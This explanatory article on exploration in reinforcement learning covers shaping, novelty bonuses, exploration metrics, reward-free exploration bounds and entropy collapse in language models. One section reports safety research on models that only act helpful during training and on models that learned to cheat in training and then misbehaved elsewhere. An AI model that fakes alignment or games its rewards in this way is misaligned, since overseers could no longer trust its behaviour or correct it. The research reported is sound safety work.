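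The best runs make this effect look larger than it is. The run that reached 80.0% came from a group that gained 4.5 points on average. Choosing the best run also requires a test with correct answers, which is information that random rewards are supposed to exclude. Memorized test answers still can't easily explain the average gains, because the problems were new. The dispute remains open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

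### Does a novelty bonus change the final behaviour?

A bonus changes what the agent tries, so it can also change what the agent ends up doing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified an exception in 1999, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state. For moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives the additional reward

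$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states their theorem that the policies that are optimal with this additional reward are the same ones that are optimal without it. This is because the potentials cancel. In the corridor, suppose the potential of each position is its number divided by 20, and the potential is 0 once the episode ends. Each correct choice before the last then earns 0.05. An agent that fails at position 12 has collected 0.60 and loses it when the episode ends, for a total of 0. An agent that gets through collects 0.95, loses it at the last step and keeps the task's reward of 1. The returns are the same as before, but the agent now finds out after every choice whether that choice was right.

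An ordinary novelty bonus has no such guarantee, because it depends on the agent's history and isn't subtracted later. If the corridor agent could retreat, and a bonus added 0.05 for every step forward but subtracted nothing for a step back, the agent could earn more by walking back and forth than by finishing. A count-based bonus limits this problem because it fades with repetition, but the agent may have learned the habit by then. Bonuses for prediction error may never fade, as with the noisy TV.

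*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert any intrinsic reward into an extended potential-based form and proves that the conversion preserves the set of optimal policies. The conversion doesn't determine which of these policies the agent learns. In the corridor with a fork, a higher potential in the left passage would draw the agent left, even though both passages would remain equally rewarding overall.

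Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, measured how much bonuses change behaviour in small grid worlds. They mostly chose tasks that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they had a baseline. They trained agents with a count bonus, a bonus for random choices or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, each with and without a conversion of this kind, and did ten runs of each combination. Their measure, policy divergence, compares where trained agents spend their time. It is 0 if an agent divides its time among the squares exactly as an agent without a bonus does, and 2 if the two never visit the same square. A value of 0.40 means that they spend 20% of their time differently.

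| Bonus (ordinary / converted) | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Random choices | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

The conversion brought behaviour closer to that of the agent without a bonus in only 5 of the 12 cases. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these agents didn't always reach an optimal policy, and several policies may be optimal. The figures overstate the effect of the bonuses. Agents without a bonus failed to learn in two of ten runs on each of the key-and-door and two-door tasks, so some of the divergence is the difference between success and failure. Two agents trained without a bonus would also differ from each other, and the comparison doesn't show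 by how much.

Some of the changes were improvements. With the count bonus, the agent succeeded in all ten runs of the key-and-door task, although the trained agent often took a route to the key that was one square longer than necessary. But in the four-room task, all three ordinary bonuses lowered the average reward.

### Does training also explore motives?

In 2026 some AI safety researchers extended the argument about underspecified rewards from a model's behaviour to its motives. They define a motive as a high-level feature inside the model that describes the kind of character it is playing, stays fairly stable across situations and helps cause its behaviour. They don't claim that models have feelings. A reward depends on actions, and many motives can lead to the same action. For example, a model that is helpful and one that only acts helpful during training would earn the same reward.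 Training would reinforce whichever motive happened to be active during the successful attempts.

They conclude that developers should influence which motives a model explores, for example by prompting it, filtering its attempts or adjusting its internal activity. The model can still earn a high reward under these interventions, so training will probably put less pressure on it to evade them. Developers already have commercial reasons to improve how models explore actions, but weaker reasons to care about motives as long as the model performs well.

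The main evidence comes from experiments in which the framing of an action changed what the model learned from it. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in its training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour, even though they still cheated. Other researchers found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave broadly, but that the broad misbehaviour largely disappears when the training requests present the code as teaching material. This experiment used supervised training, so the model did not explore.

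The proponents acknowledge that none of this evidence distinguishes exploring motives from exploring actions. They also doubt that the effects of such interventions would survive heavy training. A model might learn to describe its intentions as good while something else drives its behaviour, and shaping what it says about itself would not fix that. Long reinforcement learning might also produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't depend on any character.

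Another objection is that "motives" may only be a human label for patterns of action. The framing experiments partly counter this, since models that behaved alike in training later behaved differently elsewhere, so their training behaviour doesn't fully describe them. But the models could have differed only in separate habits, each tied to particular prompts. To justify talk of motives, researchers would need to measure a motive inside a model and use it to predict behaviour in new situations better than they could from a record of the model's past actions and prompts.

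## How is exploration measured?

The comparisons so far are based on the number of rooms entered, maze cells visited, tasks solved or points scored. These measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders because each captures a different part of exploration.

### Coverage and entropy

*State coverage* is the share of reachable states that the agent has visited:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{states visited at least once}}{\text{reachable states}}$$

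One visit to a state counts as much as a thousand. *State entropy* measures how evenly the agent divides its visits. If $d(s)$ is the share of visits that go to state $s$, then

$$H = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s)$$

With $n$ states, the entropy $H$ of the agent's state visits is 0 if every visit goes to the same state and $\log_2 n$ if every state gets the same number of visits. Researchers often divide $H$ by this maximum to get a number between 0 and 1.

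Suppose three agents each make 100 visits in an environment with four cells.

| Visits to the four cells | Coverage | State entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.24 bits |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 2 bits |

The third agent is best on both measures, but the order of the first two depends on which measure is used. The first agent has seen every cell but has hardly any data on three of them. The second has plenty of data on two cells and none on the others.

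*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of exploring without a task, and the comparison required both coverage and entropy. The paper's own method, also called SUN, sends the agent to goals that are rarely visited but within reach. Two older methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, choose goals using the disagreement among several value estimates, and the fourth agent acts at random. In three grid worlds, all four agents reached full coverage, but SUN had the highest entropy because the others kept returning to the same areas.

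The size of the gap between agents also depends on the measure. Averaged over all of training and nearly all tasks, SUN scored 0.86 on coverage and the random agent 0.40, while on normalized entropy they scored 0.89 and 0.71. The entropy gap is narrower partly because entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of states. An agent that divided its visits evenly among 1,000 of 2,500 cells would have a coverage of 0.40 but a normalized entropy of 0.88.

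Entropy can fall even when an agent is exploring successfully. In a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, SUN's entropy decreased during training because the agent could reach the rare positions only by building up momentum, which took it through the common ones repeatedly.

Like visit counts, coverage and entropy depend on how the designer defines a state. Yang and colleagues divided each continuous dimension into 50 bins, which gives 2,500 cells in two dimensions. An eight-dimensional lunar-landing task would have needed 39 trillion cells, so they estimated entropy for that task from the distances between neighbouring points. The designer must also decide which facts to include in a state. Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022) point out in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* that Go-Explore explores Montezuma's Revenge far more widely if its cells record whether the player holds a key. A coverage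 measure that ignored the key would treat being in a room with it and without it as the same state. Including too much is also a problem. In the maze with a noisy room, for example, the agent with 91% coverage had mostly collected noise.

### Why random actions can explore badly

Policy entropy, which researchers usually average over all the agent's steps, measures how random the agent's choices are but not where they lead. In the corridor, an agent that flips a coin at every position has the highest possible policy entropy, which is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. A second agent remembers its failures, follows the route it knows and always tries left first at a new position, so it never acts at random. The table shows the second agent's worst case, in which right is correct everywhere.

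| | Coin-flipping agent | Agent that remembers failures |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Positions reached in 21 episodes, out of 21 | About 6 on average | 21 |
| State entropy, out of a possible 4.4 bits | 2.0 bits (long run) | 4.1 bits |

Half of the coin-flipping agent's visits are to position 0 and a quarter are to position 1.

In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) compared several measures on four small grid-world tasks. They trained agents with a count bonus, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a reward for policy entropy, or DIAYN. DIAYN trains the agent in a set of skills and rewards it for reaching states that let a second network identify the skill in use. They ran each method five times on each task.

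When the agents received a compact description of the grid, the count bonus led to fast coverage and the best returns. The agent's policy entropy fell quickly as it settled on a good route. When the agents received images instead, most methods failed on most tasks, and their policy entropy stayed high. High policy entropy was therefore often a sign that an agent had not learned the task.

DIAYN had the highest coverage on three of the four tasks with the compact description, but generally the worst return. Maps of its visits show that it often stayed in corners and other places that were easy to tell apart. The comparison of returns is somewhat unfair to DIAYN, because it used 25 million of its 40 million frames to learn skills without the task's reward.

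Kayal and colleagues also recorded how long each agent took to find the reward for the first, second and third time. In a task with a key and a door, the agent rewarded for policy entropy first found the reward sooner than the agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, but took longer to reach it a third time. The time to the first reward measures how well an agent searches, while the time to later ones also depends on how well it learns from success.

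### Measures of spread

With many dimensions, almost every bin is empty. Two bins per dimension already make 33.5 million bins in 25 dimensions. Some researchers therefore measure how far the visited states spread out. For states $s^{(j)}$ with $d$ coordinates, two such measures are

$$X_{\text{box}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\max_j s_i^{(j)} - \min_j s_i^{(j)}\right), \qquad X_{\text{nuc}} = \operatorname{trace}(C)$$

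The first measure is the average side length of a box drawn around the data. The second, the *nuclear norm*, is the sum of the variances of the coordinates, which lie on the diagonal of the covariance matrix $C$.

Box length and the nuclear norm can both miss large gaps in what an agent has visited. On a line of positions numbered 0 to 20, an agent that splits its visits evenly between the two ends gets the full box length of 20, the same as an agent that visits every position equally. Its nuclear norm, which in one dimension is the variance, is higher (100 compared with 36.7), although it has never visited the 19 positions in between.

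Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020), in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, found the same weakness in artificial data with 25 dimensions. When they moved two clusters of points towards opposite limits of the space, neither measure accounted for the unexplored region between them. They proposed measuring how far the distribution of visits $Q$ is from a uniform distribution $U$:

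$$X_U = -D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, Q) - D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, U), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{P(s)}{R(s)}$$

The score is 0 for perfectly even visits and negative otherwise. The second divergence is the maximum entropy minus the state entropy. The first divergence heavily penalizes states that the agent has missed. In the four-cell example, the agent with visits of 97, 1, 1 and 1 scores −4.75 bits, while the agent that missed two cells scores minus infinity. The agent that visited all four cells therefore ranks higher, as it did on coverage.

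In practice, a program has to estimate $Q$ from a sample, and most estimators give every state a nonzero probability. If the estimator assigned 0.1% to each of the two missed cells, the second agent's score would be −4.46 and it would win. Hollenstein and colleagues also found that the choice of estimator had a large effect. When points piled up at the edges of the space, one version of their measure correctly registered the loss of coverage and another did not. The version that failed at the edges seemed to do better with the two separating clusters. A uniform target is also inappropriate if researchers already know roughly where the goal is, because the agent should search near it.

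### Regret, sample complexity and later tasks

None of these measures takes the task into account. *Regret* is the total reward that the agent gives up while learning, compared with an agent that followed the best policy from the start. Over $K$ episodes it is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\right)$$

Here $V^*(s_0)$ is the best achievable value from the starting state, and $\pi_k$ is the agent's policy in episode $k$. In the corridor, each failure adds 1 to the regret of the agent that remembers, so its total regret is at most 20. The coin-flipping agent's regret grows by almost 1 per episode and reaches about a million around the time it first succeeds.

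*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes, or sometimes steps, that an agent needs before it can produce a policy $\hat\pi$ that is nearly optimal with high probability:

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

Sample complexity does not include reward lost during learning. Suppose an agent has learned all 20 correct choices but keeps using ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. It then gets through the corridor in only 36% of episodes, so its regret grows by an average of 0.64 per episode forever. Its sample complexity is still finite, because it could turn off the random choices and succeed every time. Regret is the better measure if failures during learning can do damage, as with a robot that can break, while sample complexity is more relevant if training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy matters.

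Both measures require a known reward. If the agent explores before anyone has chosen a task, researchers can measure *later task reward* by choosing a reward afterwards, training a policy on the data the agent collected, and recording how much reward it earns. The result depends on which tasks they choose and how well the training algorithm uses the data.

Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, build this idea into their definition of an exploration objective. A good score must guarantee that a moderate number of trajectories is enough to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward chosen later. Their own objective, $L_1$-Coverage, meets this condition. Leaving out actions and time steps, it is

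$$\Psi = \max_{\pi} \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d(s) + \varepsilon\, d^{\pi}(s)}$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of the explorer's visits that go to state $s$, and $d^\pi(s)$ is the same share for another policy $\pi$. The measure is large if some policy spends much of its time where the explorer has little data, so lower values are better.

This measure can settle the four-cell example. Suppose that for each cell, some policy stays there all the time, and that $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The agent with visits of 97, 1, 1 and 1 then scores 91, the agent with 50, 50, 0 and 0 scores 1,000, and even visits score 4. If a later task puts the reward in the third cell, the first agent can make up for having only one useful visit in every 100 by collecting more data, but the second agent will have no useful visits however much data it collects in the same way.

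Amortila and colleagues found a similar disagreement between measures in MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the positions and speeds into 132 cells and, over ten runs, compared policies trained for $L_1$-Coverage with policies from MaxEnt, a method that maximizes entropy. The $L_1$-Coverage policies reached about twice as many cells and, unlike the MaxEnt policies, explored both hills. But the MaxEnt policies had slightly higher entropy. The researchers conclude that entropy may not be the best proxy for exploration. They did not use the data to train policies for later tasks, so the experiment doesn't directly show which measure predicts how useful the data is. In a second task, with a pendulum, both methods reached every cell.

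### Does more exploration go with more reward?

A good exploration score doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn its task. In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) trained agents 14,400 times on six simulated control tasks, adding different kinds and amounts of random noise to their actions. They measured coverage by the divergence from uniform visits and compared it with the return of the learned policy. The table gives rank correlations for runs in which the noise stayed constant during training.

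| Task | Correlation between coverage and return |
|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.87 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 0.23 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.15 |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | −0.28 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | −0.44 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −0.88 |
| All tasks | −0.03 |

In MountainCar, using the engine reduces reward and the agent gains reward only by reaching the goal, so an agent that doesn't explore learns to stand still. In Reacher, the reward guides the agent towards the target throughout, and wandering off makes the agent's data worse. These opposite effects aren't visible in the overall correlation, which is near zero. The correlations also don't isolate the effect of coverage, since more noise lowered the reward that agents collected while exploring.

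In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared intrinsic measures with both task reward and human play. They recorded up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and the open-world 3D game Minecraft, for a total of 26 agent-game pairs and about 2.1 billion steps. They shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels in four shades and computed the measures afterwards. Human similarity is the number of different images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw.

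| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy (state entropy of the images) | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Input entropy and information gain correlated with human similarity more strongly than task reward did. But human similarity is based on which images an agent has seen, so an agent that sees many different images has more chances to see the ones people saw. An agent that did nothing scored lowest on every measure in every game, which strengthens all the correlations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the three intrinsic measures had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.19 with task reward, although seven agents are too few for a reliable estimate.

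In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain. Moving the camera produces many different images, so looking around at random raised both measures.

### Measuring exploration in language models

For a language model, policy entropy becomes *token entropy*. At position $t$ of an answer to prompt $x$, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log_2 \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

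The sum runs over every token $v$ the model could write next, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Researchers usually average this entropy over all positions. The average can be misleading because most word choices don't affect the solution. Suppose a model writes 100-token answers in which 50 tokens are coin flips between synonyms. Its average token entropy is 0.5 bits, but it always reaches the same result. Another model also writes 100-token answers, but its only coin flip is between two methods that lead to different results. Its average is 0.01 bits, even though it tries different solutions.

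The *number of distinct answers* avoids this problem. Researchers sample several responses to a question and count the different final answers. Like state coverage, this count ignores frequency. If 97 of 100 responses give one answer and the other three each give a different one, the count is four. The count also rises with the number of samples, treats two methods that reach the same answer as one, and increases as much for a new wrong answer as for a new correct one.

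Pass@k measures whether this variety includes a success. The earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, requires the true success rate $p$, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Suppose they draw $n$ attempts, with $n \ge k$, and $c$ of them are correct. Replacing $p$ with $c/n$ in the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average when $k$ is greater than 1. The unbiased estimator is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

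The denominator counts the groups of $k$ attempts that can be chosen from the $n$ attempts, and the numerator counts the groups with no correct attempt. The estimate is therefore the share of groups with at least one correct attempt. Each group consists of $k$ independent attempts, so the estimate is right on average.

For example, if one of ten attempts is correct, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is $1 - 126/252 = 0.5$, since a random half of the attempts contains the correct one half the time. The simpler formula gives 0.41, which is the true pass@5 if the true success rate is 10%. But over many samples of ten attempts at that rate, the unbiased estimator averages 0.41, while the simpler formula averages 0.35.

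With several problems, researchers should calculate pass@k for each one and then average the results. Suppose model A always solves one of two problems and never the other, while model B solves each of them 10% of the time. On a single attempt, A averages 50% and B averages 10%. With eight attempts, A still averages 50%, but B averages 57%. Averaging A's success rates first would give a pass@8 of more than 99%, even though A never solves the second problem.

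Pass@k doesn't show whether a success came from sound reasoning. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@16 of 99%. For models that act in an environment, attempts can also differ greatly in length, so a fair comparison needs a limit on the number of interactions.

### Which measure suits which question?

Coverage and state entropy are worth reporting together because each reveals failures that the other can miss. The definition of a state is worth reporting with them. The other measures are used to answer different questions.

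| Question | Suitable measure | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which places has the agent reached? | State coverage | Whether the cells omit noise and include what matters |
| Does it divide its visits evenly? | State entropy | Whether even visits are possible in this environment |
| Does it still vary its actions or words? | Policy entropy or token entropy | Whether the variation changes the outcome |
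| How widely has it explored a space with many dimensions? | Divergence from uniform visits | How the estimator treats unvisited regions |
| How much reward does learning cost? | Regret | Whether failures during training matter |
| How much experience does it need to learn the task? | Sample complexity | Whether the number is a measurement or a worst-case bound |
| Is its data useful for tasks chosen later? | Later task reward | Whether the tasks are varied enough |
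| Does a model reach different results? | Number of distinct answers | Whether the sample sizes are equal |
| Can it solve a problem within k attempts? | Pass@k | Whether guessing could succeed |

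## Can an agent explore without any reward and be ready for later tasks?

Researchers can measure later task reward only on tasks that somebody has thought of. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an agent must explore to be ready for every possible task. Their problem has two phases:

1. *Exploration.* The agent runs a number of episodes, each $H$ steps long. It observes states and actions but receives no reward.
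2. *Planning.* The agent can no longer act. It receives a reward function, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and must use its data to find a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

The reward function can be anything, even one that an adversary designed after seeing the data. The agent must therefore have a high probability of succeeding for all reward functions at once.

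In the corridor, this takes 21 episodes, one for each wrong choice and one for the full route. The agent then knows what all 40 actions do, so it can plan for any reward, such as one for going the wrong way at position 7. The problem is harder when actions have random results, because the agent has to try each action many times to estimate where it leads.

### Which states can the agent ignore?

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state $s$ *significant* at step $h$ if some policy $\pi$ reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$:

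$$\max_\pi P_h^\pi(s) \ge \delta$$

In one example, even the best action leads to a certain state only once in a million tries, so that state is insignificant when $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

Ignoring insignificant states reduces the total reward only slightly. With $S$ states and $H$ steps, there are at most $SH$ state-step pairs. The agent reaches each insignificant pair with probability below $\delta$, and a mistake there loses at most $H$ in reward, so the total loss is at most $SH^2\delta$. Jin and colleagues set $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, which keeps this loss below $\varepsilon/2$.

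For the other states, the algorithm creates its own rewards. For each state and step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then runs a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there. On arrival, the agent picks an action at random. The algorithm then collects its data by repeatedly drawing one of these policies and running it. With $A$ actions, no policy takes any given action in a significant state more than $2SAH$ times as often as the data collection does. The data therefore covers the states that the agent could plausibly need to reach in a later task.

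The agent can estimate a model of the environment by counting where each action led. Jin and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the model's estimate of every policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value under every reward function. When the agent plans with this model, the estimate for the best policy may be up to $\varepsilon$ too low, the planner may choose a policy whose estimated value is up to $\varepsilon$ below the highest, and the estimate for that chosen policy may be up to $\varepsilon$ too high. The total loss is therefore at most $3\varepsilon$, and more data makes it smaller.

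### How many episodes does it take?

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^7 S^4 A}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Later algorithms lowered the exponent of $H$ in the main term from 5 to 3. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that 3 is the best possible when the effects of actions can change from step to step. For such environments, the number of episodes required is therefore about

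$$\frac{H^3 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

- $1/\varepsilon^2$: halving the permitted error takes four times as many episodes, as with any average.
- $A$: the agent has to try each action separately.
- $S^2$: there are $S$ states to act in, and an action in any of them could lead to any of $S$ states. The agent has to learn a probability for each pair.
- $H^3$: a wrong turn can cost up to $H$ in reward, and squaring this, as with $\varepsilon$, gives $H^2$. The third $H$ arises because each step of the episode may have its own probabilities.

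Doubling the number of states therefore quadruples the number of episodes. Some of the episodes can run in parallel. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns the environment in $H$ phases, using a number of cooperating agents that grows polynomially.

### Preparing for a limited list of tasks

Far fewer episodes can be enough if only certain reward functions matter. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the main term in the number of episodes is then $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, about the same as for a single reward function known in advance. The agent doesn't need to know these reward functions while it explores, but somebody must choose them independently of the data it collects.

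The table compares the main terms, counting the episodes for a limited list and 100 states as 1.

| States | Limited list of rewards | Any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 |
| 400 | 4 | 1,600 |

To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. If a task chosen beforehand puts a reward of 1 in half of the states, the action is worth 0.5, and the agent's estimate is typically off by 0.016 because the errors for individual states mostly cancel out. But the agent will not have reached about 368 of the states, and someone who chooses the task after seeing the data can put the reward in exactly those. The action is then worth 0.37, but the agent estimates its value at 0 and would prefer an alternative worth 0.1.

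Both results also contain a second term, which can cancel the saving. With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, the main term for a limited list exceeds the second term in Li and colleagues' bound only if $\varepsilon$ is far below one billionth. For Ridel and Cohen's algorithm, the threshold is about 0.0005, which is still very strict when returns can reach 20. These are worst-case guarantees, so an agent may need much less data in practice, but they do not establish a hundredfold saving at ordinary levels of accuracy.

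Good results on 50 named tasks are evidence about those tasks and others chosen in the same way, but much weaker evidence about a task designed to target gaps in the agent's experience. Testing on a longer list doesn't fix this quickly, because the number of tasks affects the bound only through a logarithm. Going from ten tasks to a million multiplies the bound's main term by less than three, so an agent could be ready for a million named tasks without being ready for every possible task.

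*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who judges a deployed system by several safety criteria after data collection has ended. The requirement for a limited list applies if the regulator wrote the criteria without looking at the data, but only the stronger guarantee covers criteria chosen in response to the data.

### Aiming for even visits

A simpler goal is to spread visits as evenly as possible, which means maximizing state entropy. An ordinary reward can't express this goal, because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent already goes there. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, solve it with a series of temporary rewards:

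1. Start with any policy and estimate $d(s)$, the share of visits that go to each state.
2. Give each state a reward of roughly $-\log(d(s) + \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is a small constant that keeps the reward finite. Rarely visited states earn more.
3. Find a policy that maximizes this reward.
4. Add the policy to a collection with a small weight, reduce the weights of the others, and repeat from the first step.

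To explore, the agent draws one policy from the collection and follows it for the whole trajectory. The agent must keep its old policies. Suppose it starts between two rooms and its first policy always goes left. The temporary reward is then higher in the right-hand room, so the next policy always goes right. Either policy alone has an entropy of zero across the two rooms, but an equal mixture has an entropy of one bit. An agent that kept only its latest policy would keep switching between always going left and always going right.

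The first step is expensive because the agent has to run its policies again in every round to estimate the visits. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, avoid these runs. Their method, EVE, works from a table of where each action leads and computes a score $q$ for every action in every state. In the simplest case, the scores satisfy

$$q(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \mathbb{E}_{a'}\!\left[e^{q(s',a')}\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sum_{\bar s, \bar a} P(s,a \mid \bar s, \bar a)\, e^{-q(\bar s, \bar a)}$$

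The first term depends on the next state $s'$ and the actions $a'$ available there. The second depends on every state and action $(\bar s, \bar a)$ that could have come just before, and it lowers the score of states with many ways in, where the agent will often end up anyway. EVE updates the scores until they stop changing, derives a policy from them, and repeats the process starting from that policy.

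In a small grid world with a cliff, EVE reached a higher entropy than Hazan and colleagues' algorithm with fewer updates. But EVE started with the table, which an agent in an unknown environment would have to explore to build, so the method reduces computation more than exploration. It also requires actions with predictable results and a world where the agent can reach any state from any other.

Visiting states evenly is a weaker goal than being ready for any task. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) proved that an agent can get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum entropy in a number of episodes whose main term is $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, which grows with $S$ rather than $S^2$. The goal is easier to reach because missing a single state barely lowers the entropy. An agent that divides its visits evenly among 999 of 1,000 states falls short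 of the maximum by only 0.0014 bits, but a later task's entire reward might be in the missing state. Jin and colleagues calculated that a maximum-entropy method would have to reduce its error to about $1/S$ to give their guarantee. With Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, the number of episodes would then grow with $S^5$.

Visiting every place equally often can also waste effort. Suppose a robot explores a building with 1,000 places, 990 of them in a basement storeroom, and every later task is in the offices upstairs. The robot would spend 99% of its visits in the basement. If it stayed upstairs, it would collect 100 times as much data about the offices. Hazan and colleagues' method lets the designer replace the even distribution with another target, but the designer must then know something about the later tasks.

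### What changes in larger environments?

The guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail outside small environments. They require a finite list of states that the agent can recognize. A machine with 30 on-off switches has about a billion states, and the square of that is about $10^{18}$. The agent must also be able to start again after every episode, which a robot that has locked itself in a storeroom can't do. It also has to try every action in every significant state, so the theory doesn't allow for actions that do irreversible harm.

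Practical methods therefore lack the guarantee and train neural networks on reward-free data. In forward-backward learning, one network describes each state and action by a list of features, and another uses such features to predict where a policy will go. When a reward is provided, a weighted average of the features selects a policy without further training. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact version needs at least as many features as there are state-action pairs. With fewer features, the method's value estimates can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

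They also proposed a simpler version, which predicts where the policy that collected the data would go and improves on that policy once. The table shows some of their results on new tasks without further training. The first two rows are scores out of 1,000 and the others are out of 100.

| Tasks | Forward-backward | Simpler version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
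| Two-legged robot | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Ant robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Robot arm with several objects, seen in images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

The networks can handle continuous movement and images, but they are far from ready for arbitrary tasks. The robot-arm results are poor even though the tasks are ordinary and were not chosen to expose gaps in the data. The methods also learned from existing datasets, so the scores measure how well they use data, not how well an agent would collect it. The same is true of *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), which reports better results than earlier methods on 16 movement tasks but relies on data that already covers the environment widely.

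Stored data is less useful when the agent can't calculate the new reward from it and has to reach a state to find out whether it has succeeded. The agent then needs a policy that still explores. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) found that several older methods, including random network distillation, visited many regions during training but ended with policies that stayed mostly in one. Their method, ROVER, trains a single policy to spread its visits across states. In small worlds it minimizes $\sum_s d(s)^2$, the probability that two randomly chosen visits are to the same state.

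In a row of five rooms and in a maze, the finished ROVER policy covered every state again with about a tenth of the samples that the first exploration had taken. This worked with both compact state descriptions and images. But Pratticò and colleagues designed the environments to expose the older methods' tendency to swing between regions, and they tested only simple worlds with a few discrete actions.

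Another option is to prepare the agent to learn new tasks quickly. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) trains an agent on goals that a second program generates at the limit of the agent's current abilities. The agent gets several episodes per goal, so it learns to use early attempts to improve later ones. In grid worlds, it adapted better to new goals, maps and rules than agents that started from scratch or had trained with DIAYN. This approach suits cases where no agent could solve every task at the first attempt, but the agent must be allowed to explore again once the task is known.

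## Do novelty bonuses help language models find new solutions in training?

A language model starts reinforcement learning with a wide range of possible answers learned from text. Training on verified answers narrows this range because it strengthens the most common kind of correct answer more than the others, so later attempts vary less and less. Researchers call this *entropy collapse* because token entropy often falls close to zero early in training. The model may still have many unsolved questions at that point, but it keeps making similar attempts at them.

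### Entropy and reward

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to training runs with models from several families:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

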